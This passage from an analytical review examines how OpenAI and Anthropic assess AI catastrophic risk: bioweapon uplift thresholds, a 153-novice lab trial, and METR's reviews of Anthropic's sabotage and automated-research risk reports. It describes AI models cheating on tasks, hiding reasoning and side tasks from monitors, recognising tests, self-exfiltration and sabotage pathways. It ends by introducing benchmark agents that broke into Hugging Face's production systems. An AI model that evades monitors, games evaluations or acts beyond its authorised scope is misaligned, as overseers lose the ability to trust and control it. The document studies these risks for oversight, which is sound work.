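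Eight staff of SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, then tested a version of the agent that OpenAI had trained not to refuse. On ten questions that depended on finding obscure publications, the agent got four right, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. But the product seemed to change during the testing. It began to answer after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of doing long searches, and it did worse than o3 on two other sets of questions. SecureBio accessed the model through the ChatGPT platform, so those low scores may reflect a fault in the product more than a limit of the model.

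Finally, OpenAI asked seven experts to spend three to five hours each with the agent. They rated its success on their tasks at about 7.7 out of 10. They expected it to be most useful to graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields, and thought that beginners would still need laboratory skills and critical judgement. Some of its mistakes could have set people with moderate experience back by months.

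OpenAI's threshold concerns novices, yet none of these tests involved one. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent would meaningfully help a novice, and gave it a High classification as a precaution. It reasoned that its earlier models were already close to the threshold, that several small improvements can add up to a large one, and that test scores are a lower bound, since better prompts or tools might draw out more ability. These are good reasons for caution, but no single score triggered the classification, and other executives could have seen the same results and waited to apply it. When GPT-5 came out three weeks later, OpenAI justified the same classification in almost the same words.

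Anthropic had taken a similar step in May 2025. According to a summary of the *System card* for Claude Opus 4, the company could not rule out that the model gave the kind of help that called for its stricter safeguards, so it released the model with them.

### Anthropic's two thresholds

By 2026 Anthropic was using two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use a known type of weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new type.

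Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, applies both. The two products are the same model with different safeguards. On CB-1, Anthropic writes that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes, and that it has "conservatively treated" earlier, weaker models as if they did. Anthropic is less careful in the summary at the front, where it says it judges the model to have CB-1 capabilities, so someone who read only the summary would mistake a precaution for a finding. Anthropic has treated other recent models the same way, including Claude Opus 5 in July and, according to its *Transparency Hub*, Claude Sonnet 5.5.

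Anthropic is firmer about CB-2, saying that Mythos 5.1 does not cross the threshold. Its four main reasons are that the model rarely has new ideas, shows poor strategic judgement, is badly calibrated on technical matters, and makes mistakes that only an expert would catch. Much of the evidence comes from experts who worked with the model and rated its help from 0 (no better than a textbook or a web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any Anthropic model a 4.

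Three chemists used the same model and their ratings nearly covered the whole scale, which shows how rough this instrument is. Another exercise provides evidence against Anthropic's conclusion. Five PhD biologists, each paired with someone skilled at using AI models, worked on a defensive problem in plant disease. Graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from those of general microbiologists, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic agrees that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise. That is evidence that AI models can substitute for expertise, which is what CB-2 is about, although the specialists still did slightly better and were not necessarily world leaders.

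The threshold has also changed. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, from a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, records that CB-2 used to focus on assistance to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". A model that saves experts meaningful time, as the biologists' median rating implies, could plausibly have counted as assisting such a team, but it does not count as replacing a world-leading specialist, which is the new test. Anthropic calls the new wording a clarification, and may always have meant the stricter test. But an outsider comparing judgements from before and after the change cannot be sure that they were based on the same test.

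### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment so far on whether AI helps beginners in a physical laboratory. Most of the team worked at Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts. They recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Four in five participants were undergraduates, mostly in science subjects, so the group was fairly similar to the people CB-1 describes.

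An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, they attempted five tasks that together model making a virus from its known genetic sequence. A harmless virus stood in for a dangerous one. Staff told participants the goals but not how to reach them. The AI group could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4 from the start and GPT-5 from its release in August. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests.

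The team did well at fixing its method before seeing the results. It publicly registered the main outcome, completion of the three core tasks, in advance. It wrote the statistical plan and analysis code before learning who was in which group, and the staff who judged the samples did not know the groups either. The team changed one success threshold after the laboratory work ended but before learning the groups, and it disclosed the change.

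The trial's arrangement with its funders seems reasonable, but it was less independent of AI companies than a reader might assume. One of its two named funders was the Frontier Model Forum, which AI companies set up. Both funders were represented on the advisory board, which was consulted on the design and authorised publication. Hong and colleagues say that the funders had no authority over the study's design or conduct.

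| | AI and internet (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |
| The team's assumption when planning the trial | about 31 (40.4%) | about 14 (18.8%) |
| What outside experts and forecasters predicted | about 21 (27%) | about 9 (12%) |
| Completed the cell culture task alone | 53 (68.8%) | 42 (55.3%) |

Both groups did far worse on the core tasks than expected, and the AI group did no better overall than the other. The AI group was ahead on growing cells, the easiest core task, but the lead was not statistically significant. Among people who attended nearly every session, the lead on that task was significant, with 51 of 64 succeeding in the AI group and 40 of 64 in the other.

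Without registration, researchers could have led with the 51 against 40 to argue that AI helps novices, or with the 4 against 5 to argue that it doesn't. Hong and colleagues had committed to the core tasks in advance, so readers know which result is the main one and can treat the rest as hints.

### Why nine successes settle so little

Only nine people finished the core tasks, so the result depends heavily on chance. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have been ahead. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If the internet group's rate is held fixed, that range corresponds to between about one and about thirteen finishers among the 77 people with AI. The data are consistent with AI hindering novices, making no difference, or more than doubling their chances of success.

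Statisticians call this problem low power, meaning a low chance of detecting a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that a trial with so few successes would have detected a doubling of the odds of success from AI only about 36% of the time, and a tripling 73% of the time. On a standard approximation, detecting a doubling 90% of the time would take more than 400 people in each group. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that there was no difference.

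To get more out of the data, the team combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to complete a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches the earlier one by coincidence.) If 20 in 100 novices would complete a task with the internet alone, about 28 would complete it with AI, with an interval from 15 to 52. Under this model, the chance that AI helps at all is about 85%. But the team chose this analysis post hoc, after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less trust than a planned one. Its most useful finding is that mid-2025 models probably did not triple these novices' success on tasks like these.

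The AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, which suggests that the models helped modestly. But people who used the models more did not do better at cell culture, and both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Participants did separate tasks in a laboratory that someone else had equipped. They did not have to obtain materials or combine the steps into a project, so the trial cannot show whether a novice could carry out an attack.

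Even so, the result surprised most of the experts and forecasters and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat, according to a post for METR (2026) by one of the trial's co-authors. The trial also showed how novices do without AI, which experts had disagreed about, so a later trial will have a baseline.

### Newer models without a newer trial

The trial's results apply to models from mid-2025. By October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had released several far more capable models, but no laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appears to have been made public. The trial's co-author explains that part of the delay arises because companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, while this trial took a team of four more than a year to set up and run. Four new frontier models came out while it was under way.

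Money is a smaller obstacle. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a well-known set of biology test questions. The co-author proposes running a trial about every six months, covering several models at once, with companies using quicker tests in between. This schedule makes sense only if a company can tighten safeguards after a bad result, which it can do for a model it runs on its own computers but not for one whose files anyone can download.

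Other evidence gives reason to doubt that the 2025 result still holds. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how SecureBio and the research institute RAND reviewed the participants' conversations with the models. Many people had attributed the trial's result to the novices' lack of tacit knowledge, the skill that comes only from practice. The new analysis found that the models had also often given wrong advice. Its published graphic shows 2026 models choosing correctly where a 2025 model chose wrongly. Better advice could remove one barrier, but nobody has tested how much it helps novices.

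Computer-based tests have shown much larger effects than the laboratory trial did. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on biological tasks as novices with only the internet. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces 100 tasks in interpreting laboratory data, but it tests AI agents, not people working with them. The effect was 4.16 on screen but 1.42 in the laboratory, so neither kind of result can substitute for the other. The precautionary judgements of 2026 therefore still rest on the kind of evidence that overestimated the effect in 2025.

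### Can anyone refute "cannot rule out"?

"We cannot rule out that this model helps novices" describes the company's evidence more than the model. An outsider could refute it only with evidence that does rule the danger out. That would take a large trial and a definition of meaningful help, which neither company's threshold states numerically. Hong and colleagues note that experts have no agreed definition either. If OpenAI had defined meaningful help as tripling a novice's chance of completing a typical task, the trial would have counted against the worry, at least for the models and users tested. If OpenAI had chosen a 50% relative increase, the same data would have been inconclusive.

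I don't think this is a serious fault in a precaution. When a company adds safeguards because it isn't sure, we should judge the decision by how much harm each kind of mistake would do. An unnecessary filter blocks some legitimate scientists' questions, but leaving out a necessary one might contribute to an epidemic. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence. The trial's co-author agrees that companies should build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, since good ones take months to develop.

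Claims that a model is below a threshold should not get the same leniency. When Anthropic says that Mythos 5.1 does not reach CB-2, it is offering reassurance, and people may be harmed if it is wrong, so outsiders are entitled to ask which result would have changed the verdict. Anthropic's rating scale suggests an answer, since a 4 from several experts would be hard to reconcile with the claim, but the company's summary of its reasons lists weaknesses and not a score. In its favour, Anthropic applied the expanded biological safeguards it had chosen for the previous model even though it judged that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the threshold, so an error would do less damage.

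A company that takes a precaution may also have less reason to find out whether it was needed. Anthropic says that once the safeguards for a threshold are in place, it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed it. This is sensible for the company, because the answer wouldn't change what it does. But governments would still benefit from knowing, as would the makers of downloadable models, who can't rely on the same filters.

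Outsiders can usefully ask whether a company took the precautions it announced. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's biological filters did not run on conversations through its human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026, and that roughly 50,000 people had access. This is a definite failure regardless of how dangerous the model was, but outsiders learned of it only because Anthropic disclosed it. The post *ChatGPT Agent* similarly argues that a claim by OpenAI to have put its security controls for High models in place is "basically unfalsifiable from the outside".

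### What a system card should report

Readers who cannot run a trial depend on how well a company describes its tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025) proposes a standard for these descriptions, because companies' reports often give third parties too little information to confirm the tests' quality. The standard has 28 criteria in six categories: the threat a test represents, how people built and graded the test, how hard they tried to draw out the model's abilities, how the model scored, how humans scored, and what the company concluded. The paper also includes examples of good reporting for companies to copy.

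*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies the standard to three reports from spring 2025, which predate it. The paper notes that several developers already share many details with outside bodies such as government AI institutes, so outsiders may have checked the tests even when the public report gives few details. Publishing more would let a wider range of experts find flaws.

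OpenAI's card for ChatGPT agent does fairly well in these categories. For the questions on faulty instructions, it states how many questions there were, how many scientists set the human score, and how experienced they were. It explains that an AI model graded the long written answers and that OpenAI checked the grading against an expert's. It also warns that its margins of error may be too narrow. It is weakest in the last category because it doesn't state which scores would have meant High.

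Anthropic's September card specifies what counts as a "notable" score on each of its three automated tests on known weapons, and Mythos 5.1 passed that mark on two of them. The third test concerns evading the checks that suppliers of genetic material make on orders. Anthropic warns that its grading may fail designs that would work and pass designs that would not, and plans to drop the test. A notable score does not establish that a model has crossed the CB-1 threshold, and after all three tests Anthropic concludes only that Mythos 5.1 "may cross" it.

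STREAM's first version covers only tests with set questions or tasks. Anthropic's case that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2 depends heavily on experts' opinions, which the standard doesn't cover. A company could meet all 28 criteria for its automated tests without explaining why one chemist gave the model a zero when two others rated it on par with a knowledgeable specialist.

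## Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews of them

A system card can meet every reporting standard and still leave readers unsure whether the company's overall argument holds. Judging that requires checking each step of the argument against the evidence, including evidence the company doesn't publish. METR has done this for three Anthropic documents: a 2025 pilot report on sabotage by the company's models, a similar February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, and the section on automated research in a broader risk report from the same month. METR agreed with the main conclusion each time. But its questions about the pilot revealed that Anthropic had a mistaken belief about its own training, and it found the evidence on automated research inadequate to support the conclusion.

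### The pilot report on Claude Opus 4

In October 2025 Anthropic (2025) published an assessment of its models' sabotage risk, the risk that a misaligned model acts on its own initiative in ways that later contribute to a catastrophe. A misaligned model is one with goals its developers did not intend. The report excludes deliberate misuse by people. It deals mainly with Claude Opus 4, released that May, and also covers Opus 4.1, but not the newer Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

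Anthropic's scaling policy required this kind of argument only for models past a threshold that Opus 4 had not reached, so the company treated the report as practice. Bowman (2025), the report's lead author, said in the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that the work still took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people.

The report examines nine pathways by which a model could prepare the ground for a catastrophe:

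1. doing deliberately poor work across safety research in general;
2. sabotaging particular safety projects;
3. planting hidden weaknesses in code for a later misaligned model to exploit;
4. tampering with the training data of future models;
5. leaking secrets to damage the developer;
6. copying itself out of the company and running independently;
7. running inside the company for a long time without authorisation;
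8. sabotaging research at other large AI developers;
9. distorting decisions in major governments.

For each pathway, Anthropic estimated how much reassurance came from the model's limited abilities, its apparent goals and the company's monitoring. It was least able to rule out leaks, which it also considered furthest from direct catastrophic harm. Three general claims about Opus 4 support the assessment of most pathways:

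- Claim 1: the model is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that require more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- Claim 2: on complex tasks, it cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when told to.
- Claim 3: it is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one interaction to the next, though it may still misbehave in rare, isolated situations.

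SHADE-Arena, one of the tests behind Claim 2, gives a model a harmless main task and a harmful side task that it must complete without getting caught. When Opus 4 could write out its reasoning first, it could not avoid mentioning the side task in that reasoning. Anthropic warns that it may not have drawn out the model's full ability on such tests.

The claims depend on each other, so a gap in Claim 2 is also a gap in Claim 3. A model that recognised tests could behave well only during them, which would undermine much of the evidence for Claim 3. Anthropic answers that this is unlikely if Claim 2 is true, because Opus 4 would have had to do it across hundreds of simulated scenarios without ever revealing it in its reasoning.

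Anthropic concluded that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible". It gave no probability because it thought the pathways were too poorly understood for its staff to agree on one. This is honest, but it leaves outsiders without a figure to dispute. METR asked Anthropic to identify instead which evidence was critical, meaning that a different result would have changed the conclusion. A developer can do that without estimating probabilities.

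### How METR marked the argument

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) divides Anthropic's argument into its major claims and marks each one for information, rigour and agreement. The information mark reflects whether Anthropic explains its evidence clearly or leaves ambiguities it could easily have resolved. The rigour mark reflects whether the reasoning supports the claim and whether Anthropic is candid about how strong that reasoning is. The agreement mark shows whether METR believes the claim, based on this or any other evidence.

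METR can rate a claim's information and rigour as "sufficient", "non-critical" or "critical". "Non-critical" means METR found at least one significant issue but doesn't think it significantly affects the report's key conclusion. "Critical" means an issue is severe enough to make METR significantly disagree with that conclusion. METR gave the pilot no critical marks. It agreed with Anthropic about the overall risk and about each of the nine pathways, and it "mostly" agreed with Claims 2 and 3.

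METR mainly objected to how Anthropic used Claim 2. A model may need a lot of reasoning to cover up a complicated act of sabotage but very little to keep quiet about a bad goal. Training could have taught the model not to mention such a goal in its chain of thought, and could also have taught it to recognise a test without reasoning about it. METR therefore thought Anthropic was overconfident that its tests of the model's goals had not been compromised. It still considered hidden goals unlikely in Opus 4, given experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities.

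METR was also unimpressed by Anthropic's trials with "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to misbehave to test whether auditors notice. Auditors had caught them, but the faults were broad, common and easy to trigger, so this success is little help in judging whether Anthropic would catch a rare or subtle fault. For two pathways, sabotage of safety projects and tampering with training data, Anthropic had not explained how it determined the complexity of the actions the model would need to take. METR pointed out that if the company took no precautions, current models could conceivably carry out such sabotage.

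### The assurance checklist

Early in the review, METR gave Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm or deny, with a short explanation for each. It included these:

- nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous ability;
- the model had not lost reward during training for writing about deception or other misbehaviour in its chain of thought;
- no version of the model had played dumb in tests;
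- Anthropic had told METR everything that researchers would consider essential for judging how capable the model might be.

The list is meant to turn facts that only the company can know into definite statements that could prove false. For one item, Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked further and found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible. This matters because a model that loses reward for writing down harmful plans may learn only to leave them out, which makes its innocent-looking reasoning weaker evidence that its goals are harmless.

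Anthropic revised parts of the report and disclosed the episode. It wrote that "internal miscommunications" about the matter became clear only in response to METR's questions, and that the work with METR had sped up some changes in its practices. It moved away from this kind of training pressure in Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. This is the best evidence in any of the three reviews that outside scrutiny can improve a company's knowledge of its own models, because Anthropic had every reason to want a correct answer but didn't have one until METR asked for details.

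METR also tried to check the answers against what employees believed. It asked Anthropic to share the completed checklist with its staff, and asked to interview people who had not yet seen it. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers and let METR contact employees privately. By the time METR published its review, it had interviewed one person, whose account contained no substantial inconsistencies with the company's. One interview is very little evidence, and more interviews would not necessarily have caught the mistake about training, because an honest employee who shared the misunderstanding would have repeated it.

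METR cannot publish Anthropic's answers, so readers have to take METR's word that they were satisfactory. METR also could not directly verify some of the figures it received, such as Anthropic's estimates of how much effective computing power went into Opus 4 compared with earlier models. The process suits a developer that wants to find its own mistakes, but it would work much less well if the developer were prepared to lie.

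An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version lists 9 and 3. Some of these 12 were new, so METR must have dropped more than half of the original 23. Anthropic dealt with some of the dropped issues by rewriting the report and others by answering METR directly. The published review does not list the dropped issues, so readers cannot tell how many Anthropic resolved with better evidence rather than better wording.

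### Who checks the redactions

Anthropic gave METR the pilot report with and without the passages it planned to remove, and asked for public comment on the removals. METR assessed how much Anthropic was removing and of what kind, whether its stated reasons were justified, whether the removals reasonably balanced the company's interests with society's interest in transparency, and whether any removed text mattered to METR's disagreements with the report.

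The removals were fairly small and covered topics such as how Anthropic filters training data. METR found them justified on balance, but it asked for a summary of the passages comparing Opus 4 with its predecessor and with Opus 4.1, because its own judgement depended on them. Anthropic added a description of what it had shared.

METR was a little more critical of the redactions in the later report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed four of the five to the protection of intellectual property. One of those four passages contained no intellectual property, though METR agreed that it was commercially sensitive. Anthropic attributed the fifth redaction to public safety, and METR thought it should also have cited the company's operational security. METR also thought that Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside.

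These checks give readers some assurance about passages they cannot see. But the redaction test applies only to text that a company writes and then removes, so it does not require a company to justify leaving awkward evidence out of its draft. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published the evidence that Anthropic shared only in private correspondence. The section on automated research contained no redactions, even though it relied substantially on unpublished evaluations, monitoring and a staff survey.

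### Anthropic's internal reviewers

*Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, written by the head of the company's Alignment Stress-Testing team, describes the team's role. An updated version of Anthropic's scaling policy requires internal review, and the team reviewed the pilot as a trial of how this might work. Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote the review, which Anthropic published along with METR's.

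Bowman said that the team had the same information as the report's authors, checked the report's facts, and agreed with its conclusion but disagreed with some of the framing. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) announced the report in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. They write that both reviews endorse the assessment of the level of risk but raise doubts about some of the argument and evidence. They add that the core team largely agrees with the reviews but does not endorse every concern, and that more discussion could have settled some of the disagreements.

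The insiders and METR therefore agreed on the overall conclusion, but both relied on material from Anthropic, so an error in it could have misled both. METR's main objections also concerned substance, not just framing. If a model can conceal a goal without complex reasoning, part of the argument for Claim 3 fails.

Internal reviewers know the company's systems and can easily ask the colleague who trained the model. But the mistake about the chain of thought came to light only through METR's questions, even though the Stress-Testing team was reviewing the same report. Internal reviewers are also employees, and research suggests that people assigned to object provoke less rethinking than people who sincerely disagree. Publishing the internal review helps because outsiders can read objections that the report's writers did not accept.

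### The report on Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 follows the pilot's design but omits the pathway about leaks. It makes four general claims: that Anthropic's training is relatively unlikely to produce a model with coherent dangerous goals; that its assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6; that the model is very unlikely to be able to hide them from the assessment; and that limits on the model's hidden reasoning and long-term planning would make ambitious harm very difficult under the existing safeguards.

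METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the overall risk is very low but not negligible. However, it marks its agreement as "uncertain" on whether Opus 4.6 could hide bad goals from the assessment. One reason was that the assessment had missed some misbehaviour, so it might also have missed something worse. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, against 5 for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough because METR did not use identical detection methods for both models.

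The other reason was evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Anthropic had relied on freshly generated test scenarios, but METR expected the model to recognise that they were artificial. METR wanted Anthropic to find out how often this happened and whether it changed the model's behaviour. METR had raised a similar objection to the pilot, and Anthropic had by then reported warning signs of this in Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

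Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 was significantly stronger than earlier models at completing harmful side tasks unnoticed in SHADE-Arena. It then told METR privately that the experiments had methodological issues and that the model's true performance was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about this ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments. That conclusion seems right, and someone who had read only the original result could not have reached it.

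METR made this review easier to retrace than the first. METR (2026) assesses the report as Anthropic first shared it on 11 February, and a later version of the review assesses the revised report of 3 March. In the later version, METR removed two significant and six minor issues and listed each one, leaving six significant and nine minor. For example, METR had asked Anthropic to state more clearly which abilities a model would need for sabotage, ideally as testable claims, and it dropped the point after the revision. Readers can look up each dropped objection and judge whether the new text answers it.

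### A survey of sixteen staff

If AI systems could do AI research, progress might become too fast for developers to build safeguards in time. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. It reasoned that Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI research, which it treated as an "early proxy" for other fields.

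Anthropic could no longer show this with most of its automated tests of independent work, because its models already scored near the top. It relied mainly on a survey of sixteen employees, which METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes in detail. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level (L4) researcher at Anthropic within three months, with modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

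| Answer | At first | After Anthropic's follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely within three months (under 50%) | 11 | 15 |
| Likely | 3 | 0 |
| Already possible | 2 | 0 |
| No direct answer | 0 | 1 |

Anthropic sent direct messages only to the five people who had not chosen the lowest answer. It reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Four of them then gave the lowest answer. The fifth never answered the question directly, and Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different".

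The Risk Report nevertheless stated that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined". METR considered this inaccurate and updated its review, expecting Anthropic to correct the statement. The sabotage report had made a similar claim about the same survey, that 0 of 16 participants believed the model could be made into such a replacement. METR had already objected in March that this overstated the result.

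It was reasonable to check whether people had understood the question, but Anthropic should have checked with everyone. It followed up only with people who had answered yes, so answers could change only from yes to no. If a quarter of the eleven who answered no had imagined a harder threshold than Anthropic meant, two or three of them might have changed their answers to yes. METR added that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, though it saw only summaries of the exchanges.

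The survey form may also have influenced people's answers. Its title was "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" (ASL-4 is Anthropic's name for its next safety level), and staff read at the start that their answers were a main input in deciding whether the model had reached that level. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR treated this wording as a minor issue.

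### What sixteen answers can support

If all sixteen employees privately put the chance at 45%, they would all choose "under 50%". They would give the same unanimous answer if they all put the chance at 0.1%.

How much the difference matters depends on the rest of the argument. Suppose, for illustration, that a model able to replace junior researchers had a 1 in 100 chance of leading to a catastrophe. Then 45% would imply an overall risk of about 1 in 220, and 0.1% would imply a risk of 1 in 100,000. The survey cannot distinguish between these two risks, which differ by a factor of 450, and only the smaller could reasonably count as "very low".

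The small sample is a separate problem. Even if none of the sixteen put the chance at 50% or more, up to 17% of similar staff might do so, at the 95% confidence level. This assumes the sixteen were a random sample of such staff. If 17% of similar staff would give that answer, the chance of finding none among sixteen people would be 0.83^16, or about 5%. Counting the answers differently gives a higher bound.

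| How to count the survey | Dissenters | 95% upper bound on the share of similar staff who would dissent |
|---|---|---|
| As Anthropic reported it | 0 of 16 | 17% |
| Leaving out the person who gave no direct answer | 0 of 15 | 18% |
| Counting that person as a dissenter | 1 of 16 | 26% |
| Using everyone's first answer | 5 of 16 | 55% |

These figures are bounds on the share of people who would disagree, not on the risk. If Anthropic had asked 1,600 employees and found no dissenters, the upper bound on that share would have fallen to about 0.2%, but every one of those employees could still have believed that the chance was 45%. METR was therefore right to treat the small sample as a minor issue and the coarse answer options as a significant one. Colleagues who share the same information and talk to each other may also share the same mistake, so their sixteen answers may provide much less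 evidence than sixteen independent ones.

METR also doubted that people can judge such things well. It cited its own research, in which experienced developers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster when the tools had made them 19% slower. This is a good reason not to rest a safety conclusion mainly on impressions, especially when some respondents may not have used the model for long. It does not suggest that Anthropic's staff underrated AI, since the developers in METR's research overrated it.

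Anthropic could easily have improved the survey. METR recommended adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting people enter any percentage. It also asked for more respondents, neutral wording, and a description of how long each person had used the model and what kind of access they had.

### A conclusion METR accepted on other evidence

METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but found that the evidence in the report was "inadequate to establish this". With only that evidence, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed largely because of its own tests of the model and because months of public use had produced no credible report that the model had substantially automated a dangerous field of research. Further evidence that Anthropic sent in correspondence, including examples of the model's mistakes, helped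 but was not enough on its own.

The months of public use are good evidence about the model, but they can't justify the original assessment because they came after Anthropic released Opus 4.6. Anthropic probably reached a true conclusion, but its published procedure could easily have missed a danger. METR similarly acknowledged in its March review that it would have been less confident about sabotage if the model had not been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

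METR also marked its agreement as "uncertain" on whether a model's inability to fully automate research was enough to show that the risk was low. AI systems could speed up progress enormously without full automation, for example by writing all the code, running the experiments and analysing the results while people decided only the overall direction. METR thought Anthropic was probably right to treat AI research as an early sign of automation in other fields, but wanted an explicit argument for this.

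METR marks an issue as "critical" when it led METR to disagree significantly with the conclusion, so a bad argument for a conclusion that METR accepts on other grounds will not be marked critical. METR gave no critical marks here either, but it wrote that without outside evidence it would have asked for much more information and marked some issues as critical if the answers had not been good enough. A separate mark for whether the company's own evidence was sufficient would make this clearer.

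METR also worked under terms that limited its independence. Anthropic could redact sensitive information from the reviews, and in 2026 it had a general right to veto their publication. For the pilot, both sides had understood informally that Anthropic was checking only for confidential information, so the 2026 terms were worse for METR, at least formally. Anthropic did not use the veto and redacted nothing from the review of the automated-research section. In the March review of the sabotage report, METR rephrased one minor issue to reveal less about Anthropic's training. METR said it aimed to remove the general veto in future, and it later obtained wider access at Anthropic.

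The veto probably did less harm than it could have. Anthropic let METR disclose throughout the review that it was taking place, so outsiders would have noticed if it had never been published. The published criticism is also severe enough that METR probably didn't soften its conclusions much. But a reviewer needs the company's cooperation for future reviews too, and readers see only the reviews that the company allows to be published. A right to redact secrets would protect Anthropic's legitimate interests without giving it control over the verdict.

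### What Anthropic has used since

METR finished its review of the automated-research section in late April 2026. It noted that neither its review nor Anthropic's section applied to the newer Claude Mythos Preview. In its own report on that model, Anthropic judged the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", and wrote that it would need to make faster progress on safeguards to keep risks low. The Next Web reported that by August, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic deserves credit for being willing to report higher risk, but without numbers, outsiders cannot tell how far the risk has risen or what would raise it to the next level.

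Nobody appears to have reviewed the August report the way METR reviewed the earlier ones. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) pointed out that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, had the authority to request an external review but had not done so, and he thought it should next time. An outside review is more valuable when the company's own assessment of the risk is rising, as it was here.

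Anthropic has since judged automated research by whether the pace of research has undergone a sustained doubling. This is a better test than the survey question because it concerns something measurable and could detect a dangerous acceleration even if people still directed the work. But it detects the change late. If the pace doubled and Anthropic waited six months to be sure that the change would last, it would by then have made a year's worth of progress at the old rate. The company would also have to separate the effect of AI from that of hiring more researchers or buying more chips. METR had recommended leading indicators that might give earlier warning, such as spending on the inputs to AI research and improvements in the efficiency of algorithms.

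In September 2026 Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share was less than 1% in February, the month of the Risk Report, and 26% in August. The February figure fits the conclusion that Anthropic and METR both reached about Opus 4.6, though the company used newer models in the months that followed. The increase also shows that a reassuring assessment can go out of date quickly, possibly within three months.

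Anthropic disclosed that its own models made the ratings for the index. This lets the company rate far more work than its staff could read, but models from the same family as those doing the research are rating how much of it Claude led. They may consistently overrate or underrate Claude's part, and a larger sample would not correct that. An outside evaluator could test the ratings by having people independently grade a random sample of the same work without seeing the models' ratings. With 400 items, the sampling error on a share of 26% would be about four percentage points either way, which is small enough to reveal a large bias.

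## The Hugging Face intrusion and its investigations

METR's reviews tested Anthropic's arguments against the evidence behind them. In July 2026, a real intrusion tested OpenAI's assumptions about its own agents, which are models that pursue a task over many steps using tools such as a command line. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. From 11 to 13 July, agents taking this test broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform. OpenAI found out on 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended.

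### What OpenAI had predicted

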